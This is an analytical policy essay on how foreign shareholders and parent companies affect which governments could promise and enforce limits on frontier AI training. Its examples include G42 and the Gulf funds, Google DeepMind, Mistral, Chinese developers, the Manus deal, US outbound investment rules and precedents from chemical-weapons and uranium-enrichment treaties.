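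US export controls work best on chips that have not yet been delivered. If G42's approval lapsed in April, Nvidia would need a licence to send it more chips, but those already in Abu Dhabi would keep running. The United States could make them harder to resell or maintain, but it could not take them back.

The rule also requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply to keep their approved status. Export control lawyers do not know whether incorporating in an American state would meet this requirement, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Bloomberg has reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake in G42 to an American company. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to try to keep the approval than to restructure G42.

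If G42 became an American company, the United States could more easily keep a restraint commitment, because it could order G42 not to host a forbidden training run, just as it can order OpenAI not to start one.

In November, President Trump threatened to stop American companies building data centres abroad, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that helps eight of them equip sites in the Emirates. If he carries out the threat, American developers would have to rent space from foreign companies instead, and the export rules would matter more.

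#### War damage and dispersed sites

In March, attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centre zones in the Emirates. In September the company said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. Iran has also named the Stargate campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Emirates is replacing a single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites.

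A developer would have to consider carefully before moving its most valuable training run into a war zone. Splitting the campus also makes the largest runs more difficult, since training works best when the chips are close together. But many small sites would be harder to monitor by inspection or satellite than one enormous site, so a restraint agreement that depended on counting computers would be harder to check.

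#### Do shareholders make relocation easier?

The Commerce Department's list suggests that a developer does not need Gulf shareholders to gain access to a Gulf data centre. MGX owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, which are on the list, but also in Anthropic, which is not. Apple and Meta are on the list, though neither relies on a Gulf fund for capital. The list probably reflects which companies planned to build in the Emirates. Anthropic could apply for approval, or perhaps rent computers there from Amazon, though the rule does not make clear whether a cloud customer is an end user who needs approval.

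A shareholder might offer a developer cheaper power or a quicker contract. It might also help set up a new company outside American jurisdiction, but that would require staff and weights, which a passive stake does not provide. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that critics of the July rule worried that the Emirates could rent the computing power to China. A Chinese developer could rent it without owning shares in an American company.

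### Bargaining between governments

Governments rarely negotiate over one company at a time. In March 2025 the Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In May, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments agreed a framework for cooperation on AI. The United States would allow exports of advanced chips, and the Emirates would tighten their own technology controls and finance American data centres at least as large as those they built at home.

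The official explanation of the July 2026 rule shows that the bargain had come to cover many subjects. The department cited the Emirates' help in the war against Iran, their purchases and investments, and their controls on sensitive technology. It put Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The approval came after the Emirates had actively helped the American military campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026).

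If the United States proposed a cap on training, the Emirates would have reasons to object. MGX's shares would probably fall, and G42 might lose customers for its data centres. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, hopes AI services will become an Emirati export. Emirati negotiators could ask for an exemption for the Abu Dhabi campus, or for more chips or weapons in return for accepting the cap. They might also hint that the promised investment would arrive more slowly. Outsiders would struggle to tell which concessions had been traded for which.

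#### Which side has more leverage?

The United States probably has more leverage over the United Arab Emirates than the reverse. Nvidia supplies almost all the advanced chips in the Emirates, and its chips and those of its American rivals need US government approval. The approval for G42, an Emirati AI company, expires in April. The Emirates also relies on American protection during a war, and G42 has cut its ties with the Chinese technology company Huawei under American pressure.

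The Emirates have real leverage. American bases in the Gulf have become more important since the war began, and Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that American cloud companies and the Gulf were locked in to each other. But the threat to withhold investment is weaker than it sounds. Few economists expected all of the pledged money to arrive, because it works out at $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the Emirati economy's annual output.

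The shares give the Emirates another reason to object but add little to this leverage, since the country would still have the bases, the investment pledge and the data centres without them.

Saudi Arabia's case also shows that owning shares does not guarantee equal treatment. Its state investors own shares in SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Yet Humain, one of those investors, needs a licence for advanced chips, and the United States can revoke that licence for a particular product or user. The Emirati company G42 has broader approval until April. Park attributes the difference mainly to the Emirates' record on export controls and closer defence relationship with the United States.

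#### The case for Gulf money and the criticism in Congress

The Trump administration argues that Gulf investment pays for American infrastructure and keeps the region using American technology. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, said Gulf governments would turn to Chinese suppliers if the United States denied them chips. Washington also gained some oversight, since an American export control officer in the Emirates helps local authorities stop smuggling. Some of the promised investment is visible, as Core42 secured $550 million in financing in June and is expanding a New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts.

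The New York site is also useful for restraint, because American inspectors can reach the computers that Gulf investors pay for there but not computers in Abu Dhabi.

One of the two main criticisms from members of Congress is about China. In May 2025 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said it was unclear how the Gulf states would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called for safeguards the United States could verify.

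The other criticism concerns a $500 million deal in which Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The Wall Street Journal linked Aryam to Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX and G42. Democrats have asked whether the deal influenced the chip approvals. They promised to investigate if they won Congress, and they have since won it. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and Trump has said he did not know about the deal.

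No public evidence proves that the investment changed a decision on chips. But a stake in the president's family business could matter more to a restraint commitment than a stake in Anthropic, because the president decides whether to keep enforcing a halt. An American investor could also buy such a stake.

### Lobbying and election money

Federal law (52 U.S.C. 30121) bars foreign governments, foreign companies and individuals who are neither citizens nor permanent residents from giving or spending money in U.S. federal, state or local elections. In 2011 a federal court upheld the ban against two foreign residents who wanted to make small donations, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year. GIC therefore cannot pay for advertisements urging voters to defeat a senator who supports a training cap.

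The ban leaves several other routes open:

- **American companies.** A company incorporated in the United States can spend on elections even if foreigners own part or all of it, provided it uses money earned in the country and Americans or permanent residents make the decisions.
- **Arguments about policy.** The court in the 2011 case noted that the law does not stop foreigners from speaking about issues. A foreign fund could buy advertisements against a treaty if it did not support or oppose a candidate.
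- **Ballot measures.** The Federal Election Commission has treated these as outside the federal ban, although some states have passed bans of their own.
- **Lobbying.** Foreign governments may hire American lobbyists, who must normally register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 and disclose their work.
- **Think tanks.** Foreign governments may fund policy research. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, found that the Emirates was the largest foreign government donor to leading American think tanks between 2019 and 2023, with about $17 million.

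Enforcement of the law requiring foreign agents to register is uncertain. In 2022 a jury acquitted Tom Barrack, a friend of Trump, of acting as an unregistered agent of the Emirates. In February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal cases under the law to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

Federal law sets no level of foreign ownership at which an American company is barred from spending on elections, but some cities and states have tried to set one. Under a 2020 law in Seattle, a company may not spend on city elections if one foreign investor owns at least 1% of it or foreign investors together own at least 5%. GIC owns about 1% of Anthropic, according to The Business Times, which is roughly the first limit. Foreign investors together may well own more than 5%, so the law would probably bar Anthropic. Courts have blocked similar laws in Minnesota and Maine,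 partly on the grounds that a small foreign stake does not make a company's speech foreign.

Domestic money is much more visible than foreign money in AI politics. Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours AI safeguards. A foreign fund that wanted to defeat a cap could let American investors pay for the campaign.

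### What does foreignness add?

Foreign and domestic owners both lose money if development stops, and domestic owners usually lose more. Fortune (2026) expected Amazon and Google to be among the biggest winners from Anthropic's listing, well ahead of any sovereign fund. American shareholders can also vote for politicians who oppose a halt and legally donate to them. Some have also had better access to the company. Before the listing, Spark Capital, an American venture firm, had a director on Anthropic's board and a stake worth $7 billion, according to The Business Times. GIC had a larger stake but has disclosed no board seat.

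#### Many small shareholders

A small shareholder who funds a campaign pays its full cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 that, for this reason, large groups often fail to act even when every member would gain.

Suppose again that a training cap would halve Anthropic's May valuation, a loss of $482.5 billion. Suppose also that a $100 million lobbying campaign would make the cap one percentage point less likely. The campaign would be worth this much to all shareholders together:

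1% × $482.5 billion = $4.825 billion

A shareholder with 1% would gain about $48 million and would not fund the whole campaign itself. Amazon, with 14.7%, would gain about $709 million and would be willing to fund it all. If Amazon paid, the smaller shareholders would benefit without contributing. The same reasoning applies whether a saver is Norwegian or American.

#### One fund with several stakes

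A fund with shares in several developers has more reason to act. MGX has not disclosed the size of its stakes, but suppose it owned 1% of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Using values of $965 billion, $852 billion and $250 billion, and assuming that a general cap halved all three:

1% × 50% × ($965 billion + $852 billion + $250 billion) = $10.3 billion

The same one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a cap would now be worth about $103 million to the fund, slightly more than the cost of the campaign. A single decision-maker could act without persuading dozens of other investors, and Sheikh Tahnoon could raise the subject through his government for almost nothing.

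Such a fund might also care less about a restriction on one company. If the government stopped only Anthropic, some customers would move to OpenAI, and MGX would recover part of its loss there. It would have the most reason to oppose a cap on every developer, which an international agreement would need.

A fund that holds shares in every competitor could also welcome a truce between them, since it helps finance them all. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found a similar effect among American airlines in 2018. They estimated that fares were about 3% to 7% higher because the same large investors held shares in competing airlines, though other researchers dispute the result. If the effect exists in AI, common owners might prefer slower spending, as long as they believed no outside rival would overtake their companies.

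Domestic investors also hold stakes in several developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have overlapping groups of sovereign funds and institutional investors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia would also lose chip sales under a cap, so it has a far stronger motive to oppose one than most sovereign funds do. But MGX, unlike Nvidia, has a government that can link its shares to military bases, arms purchases and war.

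### Could foreign shares make an agreement easier?

An investor state might support restraint if the agreement protected its investment. Suppose a treaty capped new training runs but let companies keep selling existing models. Anthropic and OpenAI would face less competition from newcomers and could spend less on the next generation, which could raise their profits. The Emirates would share in those profits through MGX, whereas a state without shares would give up the chance to build its own frontier model and get no profits in return.

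The United States could add other benefits, such as guaranteed access to the best models or a share of the money they earn. Deals that combine investment with access already exist. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced a multi-year partnership with G42 and Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, which plans to use OpenAI's models to manage oil production. It also reports that Abu Dhabi investment firms signed new agreements with OpenAI on financial analysis and the use of AI in government. An agreement could make that access depend on the Emirates refusing to host forbidden training.

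If the Emirates broke its promise, the president could also freeze MGX's shares. An investor state with billions of dollars in American companies therefore has more to lose by cheating than a state with no such investments. For this to work, other investors must believe that the United States would freeze assets only for a serious breach. Otherwise they would sell their shares or demand a higher return.

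Access also depends on the government continuing to allow it. SK Telecom lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model while it was a shareholder, and the June restrictions cut off every other foreign user of the model. A state asked to give up its own AI ambitions would want a firmer guarantee than a commercial contract that the Commerce Department could interrupt at short notice.

A state does not need to own shares to accept such a deal, either. The United States could offer models and chips to Kenya or Brazil on the same terms, and the Emirates removed Huawei equipment mainly to get chips. If a state does own shares, the United States can offer it less, because it already benefits if the developers stay profitable. Shares would help least with China, which has far more capacity to build rival models than any Gulf state but owns very little of the American developers.

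## Which state can promise for a developer that is itself owned or financed from abroad?

A state can still enforce its orders against a developer at home when foreigners hold only small stakes in it. The state's promise is much less reliable if the developer has a foreign parent, a company abroad that controls it, usually with more than half of the votes. The parent decides what to train and may own the computers, and the developer's home state cannot enforce an order against the parent abroad.

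### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is the clearest case of a developer owned from abroad. Its headquarters are in London, where its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, works, but it belongs entirely to Alphabet, Google's American holding company. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, the London laboratory it already owned, with Google Brain, a research group based in California. DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for a legal structure that would make them more independent, and Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

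Suppose that Google planned a Gemini run above an agreed limit. Staff in London and California would write the code, and the run would use data centres in the United States and Finland. (Google does not publish where it trains each model.)

| What the run needs | What Britain could do | What the United States could do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in London | Forbid them to take part, and inspect their offices | Order Alphabet to take them off the project |
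| Engineers in California | Nothing it could enforce | Forbid them to take part |
| Computers in the United States | Nothing | Shut them down and inspect them |
| Computers in Finland | Forbid the British company to use them | Order Alphabet to stop, but inspect only with Finland's consent |
| British customers for the finished model | Ban its sale in Britain | Order Alphabet not to release it anywhere |

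The British and American governments would both need new legislation. The closest existing British law is probably the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make regulations in an emergency. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament has not approved them. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons could pass a permanent statute more easily than an American president could get one from Congress.

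Even with that statute, Britain could promise only that nobody in Britain would work on a forbidden training run. Google could move the project to its staff in California, and the model might still appear, though losing the London researchers would slow the work. An investor with 1% of Anthropic has no similar way around an American order.

Britain's arrangements with Google are voluntary. Google and other developers made safety commitments in 2024 at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and told Time magazine that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the release. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments, which it denied. Ministers had no law under which they could enforce the commitments.

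The United States could deliver much more, because an order to Alphabet would cover what its subsidiaries do. American rules on investment in China already place duties on American parents for their "controlled foreign entities", which National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) defines as non-American entities with an American parent. Alphabet therefore could not avoid a ban on buying into a Chinese developer by doing so through its London company. Congress could write a training cap the same way.

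Britain could obstruct such a cap if it had not joined the agreement. The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid people who do business in Britain from complying with foreign measures that damage British trade. During the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, ministers used the Act to make four companies carry out contracts that President Reagan had tried to stop. A British government would be unlikely to use it to protect a dangerous training run, but an American promise that covers work in London depends a little on British goodwill.

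The United States also has no authority over British researchers who leave Google. David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known scientists, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Only Britain could order it to stop a training run in Britain. A complete promise about the work now done at Google DeepMind therefore needs both governments, although the American promise would cover most of it.

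### Mistral

Mistral, a French developer, has many foreign shareholders but no foreign parent. Its models have generally been less capable than the best American ones, so it counts as a frontier developer only under a broad definition.

ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing advanced chips, became Mistral's largest outside shareholder in September 2025, when it paid €1.3 billion for about 11%. It also received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which advises the company. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of just over €21 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Mistral sammelt 3 Milliarden Euro für KI-Expansion ein* (2026). Samsung Electronics led the round, and *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund as one of the co-leaders. ASML, Nvidia, Luxembourg, BlackRock-managed funds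 and the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz also took part.

Nobody has published the resulting stakes, but the price sets limits on them. If the valuation includes the new money, all the investors in that round together bought at most:

€3 billion ÷ €21 billion = 14.3%

Samsung's new stake must be smaller than that. ASML's earlier 11% stake would have been diluted to about 9.4% (11% × 85.7%), not counting any shares it bought in the new round.

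The division of votes at Mistral is also unpublished. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a type of French company whose owners can write almost any voting rule into its statutes, so an investor's share of the company's value may not indicate its share of the votes. No single foreign investor is known to control Mistral, and the Dutch government has no more authority over it than the Japanese government has over OpenAI.

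France could pass a law limiting what Mistral trains and enforce it at the company's Paris headquarters and French data centres, but French inspectors would need local consent to work elsewhere. Mistral announced in February that it would build computing capacity in Sweden, so a French law might not be enough for France to check what the company is doing.

The European Union's AI Act covers the whole bloc, but its enforcement powers concern models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must then assess those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Because the Act largely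 exempts research before release, the Commission could keep a dangerous Mistral model off the market but could not clearly stop the company from training it.

The Act also excludes systems built exclusively for military use. Mistral's customers include the French armed forces, according to trend's *FT: Samsung erwägt Einstieg bei KI-Firma Mistral*. Only France could promise limits on that work.

France might not be allowed to promise limits on the civilian work without the EU. Under the EU treaties, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules, and a treaty on training civilian models might well affect the AI Act. The Commission set a precedent in September 2024, when it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI for the whole Union and the member states did not sign separately. National security remains each member state's own responsibility,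 so both France and the EU would probably have to sign a restraint treaty.

The United States' leverage over Mistral comes from the company's suppliers rather than from the American funds among its owners. In July, trend reported, Mistral and Microsoft agreed a deal worth billions to expand Mistral's computing infrastructure together. The United States could order Microsoft to stop helping and refuse to license Nvidia's chips for export. These steps could make a large French training run difficult even if France had promised nothing.

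### Who owns Chinese developers?

China has the strongest claim to promise for Chinese developers, although several of them are formally foreign companies. The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures* notes that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are registered in the Cayman Islands, a British territory.

The structure lets foreigners invest in businesses that Chinese law restricts to Chinese owners. Investors buy shares in a Cayman company, which owns a subsidiary in China. The Chinese company that holds the operating licences signs contracts giving that subsidiary its profits and a say in how the business is run. The foreign investors therefore have a claim on the business through these contracts but do not own it.

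Under the incorporation test from *Barcelona Traction*, ByteDance's parent company counts as a Cayman Islands company, and Britain conducts the islands' foreign relations. But other states are unlikely to ask Britain to promise restraint for ByteDance, because its engineers, managers and most of its computers are elsewhere.

The developers differ considerably in who owns them:

| Developer | Where the top company is registered | Known owners |
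|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Mainland China, with shares listed in Hong Kong | Local government funds; Saudi Aramco's Prosperity7 |
| MiniMax | Cayman Islands, with shares listed in Hong Kong | Founders, Alibaba; the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought into the offering |
| ByteDance | Cayman Islands | About 60% global institutions, by the company's own account in 2023 |
| Moonshot AI | Offshore, considering a move to China | Chinese technology companies and venture funds |

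Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026, and anyone who can trade there can buy their shares. MiniMax's founders hold shares with extra votes, so foreign buyers have little more say in the company than they do at SpaceX. Zhipu has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, since January 2025. Its work matters to any agreement. According to a joint investigation by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's select committee on China, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. China could not recall that model because Zhipu had published its weights, though it could still stop the next one.

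The congressional report also says that leading Chinese developers are covering heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The report aims to reduce American use of Chinese models, which is a reason to stress state backing, but Chinese reporting points in a similar direction. *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem* (Yue, 2026), published by Caixin, describes a regulatory clean-up that is pushing out weaker private funds and leaving state funds dominant.

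China can give a developer orders without owning shares in it. Companies must already register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. State shares may still help officials see what a company is doing. Since 2021 a state-controlled investor has owned 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to appoint one of its three directors.

State ownership could also make a halt harder. Funds belonging to cities such as Hangzhou and Zhuhai have invested in Zhipu, and those cities would lose money, jobs and prestige if its work stopped. Chinese owners, rather than foreign ones, would then have a motive to ignore violations. Chinese local governments have often protected favoured industries from central orders, as they did for years when Beijing tried to close surplus steel mills. The central government could probably overrule them on a matter it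 considered important enough.

### How China undid the sale of Manus

Meta's failed purchase of Manus is the best evidence of China's power over a company registered abroad. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. It builds on other companies' models, so it is not a frontier developer.

The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect created Manus. After a funding round led by the American venture firm Benchmark, it moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta announced its purchase of Manus for about $2 billion on 29 December 2025 and completed it early in 2026. Chinese regulators started reviewing the deal in January, and in March they barred two co-founders from leaving China.

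On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that the office in charge of security reviews had prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to undo it. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, in the state-run Global Times, says the office acted in accordance with "laws and regulations" but does not explain how these applied to a Singapore company. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* argues that the decisive factor was where the technology was built, and cites a New York Times report that Manus still had development teams in Beijing and Wuhan. The Decoder and Global Times both describe a company that had largely left China. If they are right, China was claiming authority over work done before the company moved.

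The companies unwound the deal, although someone briefed on the decision had told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to unwind and that the order was mostly a warning. In June, Manus's early backers, including Tencent and the investment firms HSG and ZhenFund, were planning to buy it back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By September it was operating independently, and in October its parent raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026).

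China had leverage over Meta and Manus even though it had no authority to send officials into Meta's offices in California or Manus's in Singapore. Two founders could not leave China, several of the investors had large businesses there, and Chinese advertisers had supplied about a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024. Meta never challenged the order in court. A government with this much leverage could probably stop a Chinese developer from moving a forbidden training run to Singapore or the Gulf, as long as the people running it still had families, colleagues or assets in China. It would have less leverage over a team that had left for good.

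#### Chinese limits on foreign money

China has since made it harder for developers to take American money or leave. In April regulators told Moonshot AI and StepFun, another start-up, to refuse American investment unless the government approved it, according to The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*, which relays a Bloomberg report. ByteDance needs clearance before it can let existing shareholders sell to Americans.

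The securities regulator has also told lawyers that holding companies set up abroad after new listing rules took effect in 2023 must move their registration to China before they can list outside the mainland. The Straits Times' *Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China* reports that in 2026 the regulator had approved Hong Kong listings for six companies with such structures, against 50 in 2025. The same article cites a law firm whose figures imply about 26 for 2025, which would still be a steep fall. StepFun has started dissolving its offshore structure, which takes six to twelve months, and Moonshot has discussed doing the same with lawyers.

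Moving the registration of a developer's ultimate parent company to China makes a restraint commitment simpler, because China then does not have to explain why its promise covers a Cayman Islands company.

### American limits on investing in China

The American rules apply to investors, who must report some investments in Chinese chip and AI companies and may not make others. The rules began with an executive order from President Biden in August 2023, and the Treasury has enforced them since January 2025. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) reports that the first penalty was $200,000, for failing to report an investment of about $92,000.

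In December 2025 Congress put the outbound investment programme into statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains that the programme had previously rested on emergency powers. The act passed as part of the annual defence bill, which suggests that Congress can legislate on AI when the subject is China, though it struggles to regulate AI at home.

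The Treasury proposed rules under the act on 22 October 2026. The current rules ban investment in a Chinese developer if its system is for military or mass surveillance use, or if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Investments in developers of less powerful systems may only need to be reported, or may face no requirement. The proposed rules would ban investment in a covered company that develops any AI system, whatever its power or purpose, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). Building a product on someone else's model would count as development. The firm expects the ban to reach most Chinese companies with an AI product.

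The Treasury said that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" can now distinguish advanced models. It was deciding which companies Americans may finance, where a broad ban has few drawbacks. A treaty on training must separate permitted runs from forbidden ones, and many proposals use a computing threshold to do so. If an American delegation proposed one, Chinese negotiators could quote the Treasury's sentence in response.

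Under the proposal, a company registered offshore could also count as Chinese if its managers mainly direct it from China or if a Chinese person has the power to control it, by votes, contract or other means. This resembles the reasoning that observers saw in the Manus case. Manus has been subject to both governments' controls, since in 2025 the Treasury asked Benchmark about its investment in the company, according to Semafor. Both governments now consider where people do the work. That would be a sensible basis for dividing responsibility in an agreement, but both could claim the same company if its engineers were in Beijing and its managers in California.

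Investors can comment on the proposed rule until 7 December, and the Treasury must issue the final rule by mid-March 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Treasury Releases Proposed Rule To Implement COINS Act* (2026). Violators could be fined up to twice the value of the investment and have to sell it. But Dechert finds that the proposal largely keeps the exceptions for passive investors. An American index fund could probably keep holding MiniMax shares bought on the Hong Kong exchange, so the rule will not completely separate American investors from Chinese AI developers.

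### Does separate ownership make promises easier to keep?

Separation removes some practical obstacles. A Chinese order to stop training would not harm American shareholders who might complain to Washington, and fewer companies would have a partner in the other country to whom they could hand a project. The National Law Review article notes that the Treasury may publish a database of covered foreign companies. That database could help American negotiators list the developers that a Chinese promise should cover.

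The cost is that each country loses a financial interest in the other's success. Suppose that a state secretly broke an agreement, that its developers gained $100 billion as a result, and that the other side's developers lost $60 billion. If no investor held shares across the divide, its investors would gain the full $100 billion. If investors on each side owned 10% of the other side's developers, the cheating state's investors would gain less:

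90% × $100 billion − 10% × $60 billion = $84 billion

At 1% the gain would be $98.4 billion. Cross-ownership reduces the temptation to cheat, but only large holdings reduce it much, and Chinese investors are not known to own large stakes in American frontier developers. A government that broke the agreement for military reasons might ignore these financial incentives.

American investors such as Susquehanna have been among ByteDance's largest shareholders, which ought to encourage the United States and China to cooperate over the company. The two governments fought over it anyway. In 2020 China tightened its export rules in a way that let it block a sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm, and in 2024 Congress passed the law forcing a sale. Losing shared ownership of this sort therefore removes a fairly weak restraint.

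Foreign investors also have information about the developers they fund. An American venture firm with a director on a Chinese start-up's board would know roughly how much computing power the start-up was buying. The director could not lawfully pass on everything she learned, so this knowledge is no substitute for inspections, but the two governments have not agreed on inspections.

The separation is probably more a result of distrust than a cause of it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the proposed rule would "prevent our adversaries from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). Officials who describe the other side's developers this way will find it harder to persuade their own legislators to trust its promise of restraint, whoever owns those developers.

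Investors from other countries can still own shares in both American and Chinese developers. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX, which has shares in American developers, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which bought into the Chinese developer MiniMax. If the United States stopped training and China did not, his funds might recover some of their American losses through MiniMax's shares in Hong Kong. An agreement that bound both countries would remove that hedge.

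## How have earlier agreements bound companies with foreign owners, and what could an AI agreement copy?

Arms control treaties generally make each state responsible for what happens on its territory, and the state regulates the factories and laboratories there whether their owners are local or foreign. A few rules do depend on ownership, notably those for uranium enrichment, American nuclear reactors and American defence contractors. These rules mostly protect secrets and dangerous materials, and none of them limits how far a company may improve its product.

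### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It has to cover private industry because many weapons ingredients have ordinary uses. For example, manufacturers put thiodiglycol in inks, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step.

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) requires each state to ensure that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes "within its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control". The state must declare relevant plants every year and give inspectors access to them. Article VII (*General undertakings*, same website) requires each state to forbid "natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory" to do what the Convention forbids states to do, and to back the ban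 with criminal law. Legal persons include companies, and neither article mentions shareholders. If BASF, a German company, makes a listed chemical in Louisiana, the United States declares the plant and admits the inspectors.

The OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note from the treaty's inspection body, describes the Chemical Weapons Convention as "not self-executing", so each state needs its own law. In Britain, companies file declarations in a secure database and a national authority passes them on, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025*. The American statute lets a company sue the US government if an inspection takes its property or leaks its trade secrets. Foreign owners benefit through the company, so they have less need for a remedy of their own.

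OPCW inspectors had completed 3,000 industry inspections by August 2015, or about 160 a year (Diplomat Magazine, 2015). The OPCW planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic. Roughly 5,000 plants qualify for inspection, so at that rate inspectors would visit the average plant about once every 25 years, though they visit riskier plants more often.

The Chemical Weapons Convention works partly because companies wanted it. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, so the American chemical industry lobbied the Senate to ratify it. Inspectors also have a fairly simple job at most plants, confirming that nobody is making any of the substances on a short list.

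Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments have caused more trouble than private owners. In November, Britain told the OPCW's members that Russia was the gravest threat to the treaty, citing the 2018 nerve agent attack in England and the use of riot control agents in Ukraine (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Russia denies breaking the treaty. Members also pay their contributions late. *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes the OPCW's director-general as saying that about €20 million, a quarter of the budget, had not arrived. She asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December.

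Article VII requires states to extend their criminal law to citizens who break the rules abroad, but not to companies. This omission hardly matters in a treaty with 193 member states, because the country where a plant stands will nearly always have a duty to stop it. In an AI agreement between the United States and China, copying the article word for word would leave a serious gap. If OpenAI trained a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi through an Emirati subsidiary, Washington would have to prosecute the Americans involved but might not have to stop the company.

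### Urenco

The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, and two German energy companies, RWE and E.ON, share the rest. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up the arrangement in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, which forbids the joint enterprise to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. A committee with one representative from each government supervises safeguards, secrecy, exports and changes of ownership, and decides unanimously.

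The arrangement does not depend on state ownership, since private companies hold the German third and Germany is still responsible for keeping its part of the promise. Through the committee, each government also has a say over who may buy shares. Britain announced in 2013 that it planned to sell its stake, but no sale followed.

In 1992 the three governments made a further agreement with the United States so that Urenco's technology could be used in an American plant. Urenco and several American partners planned to build the plant in Louisiana. The project later moved to Eunice, New Mexico, the partners left, and Urenco owned all of it by the time production began in 2010. The agreement still applied because it bound the governments and covered the technology.

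It also restricts what the United States can do with a plant on its own territory. The uranium may be used only for peaceful purposes, so the Energy Department has treated it as unavailable for fuelling the reactors that make tritium, a gas used in American warheads. Foreign ownership strengthened a restraint here because the owners' governments had insisted on it before sharing something the United States wanted. Singapore and Abu Dhabi have less bargaining power because they supply Anthropic with money, which it can get elsewhere.

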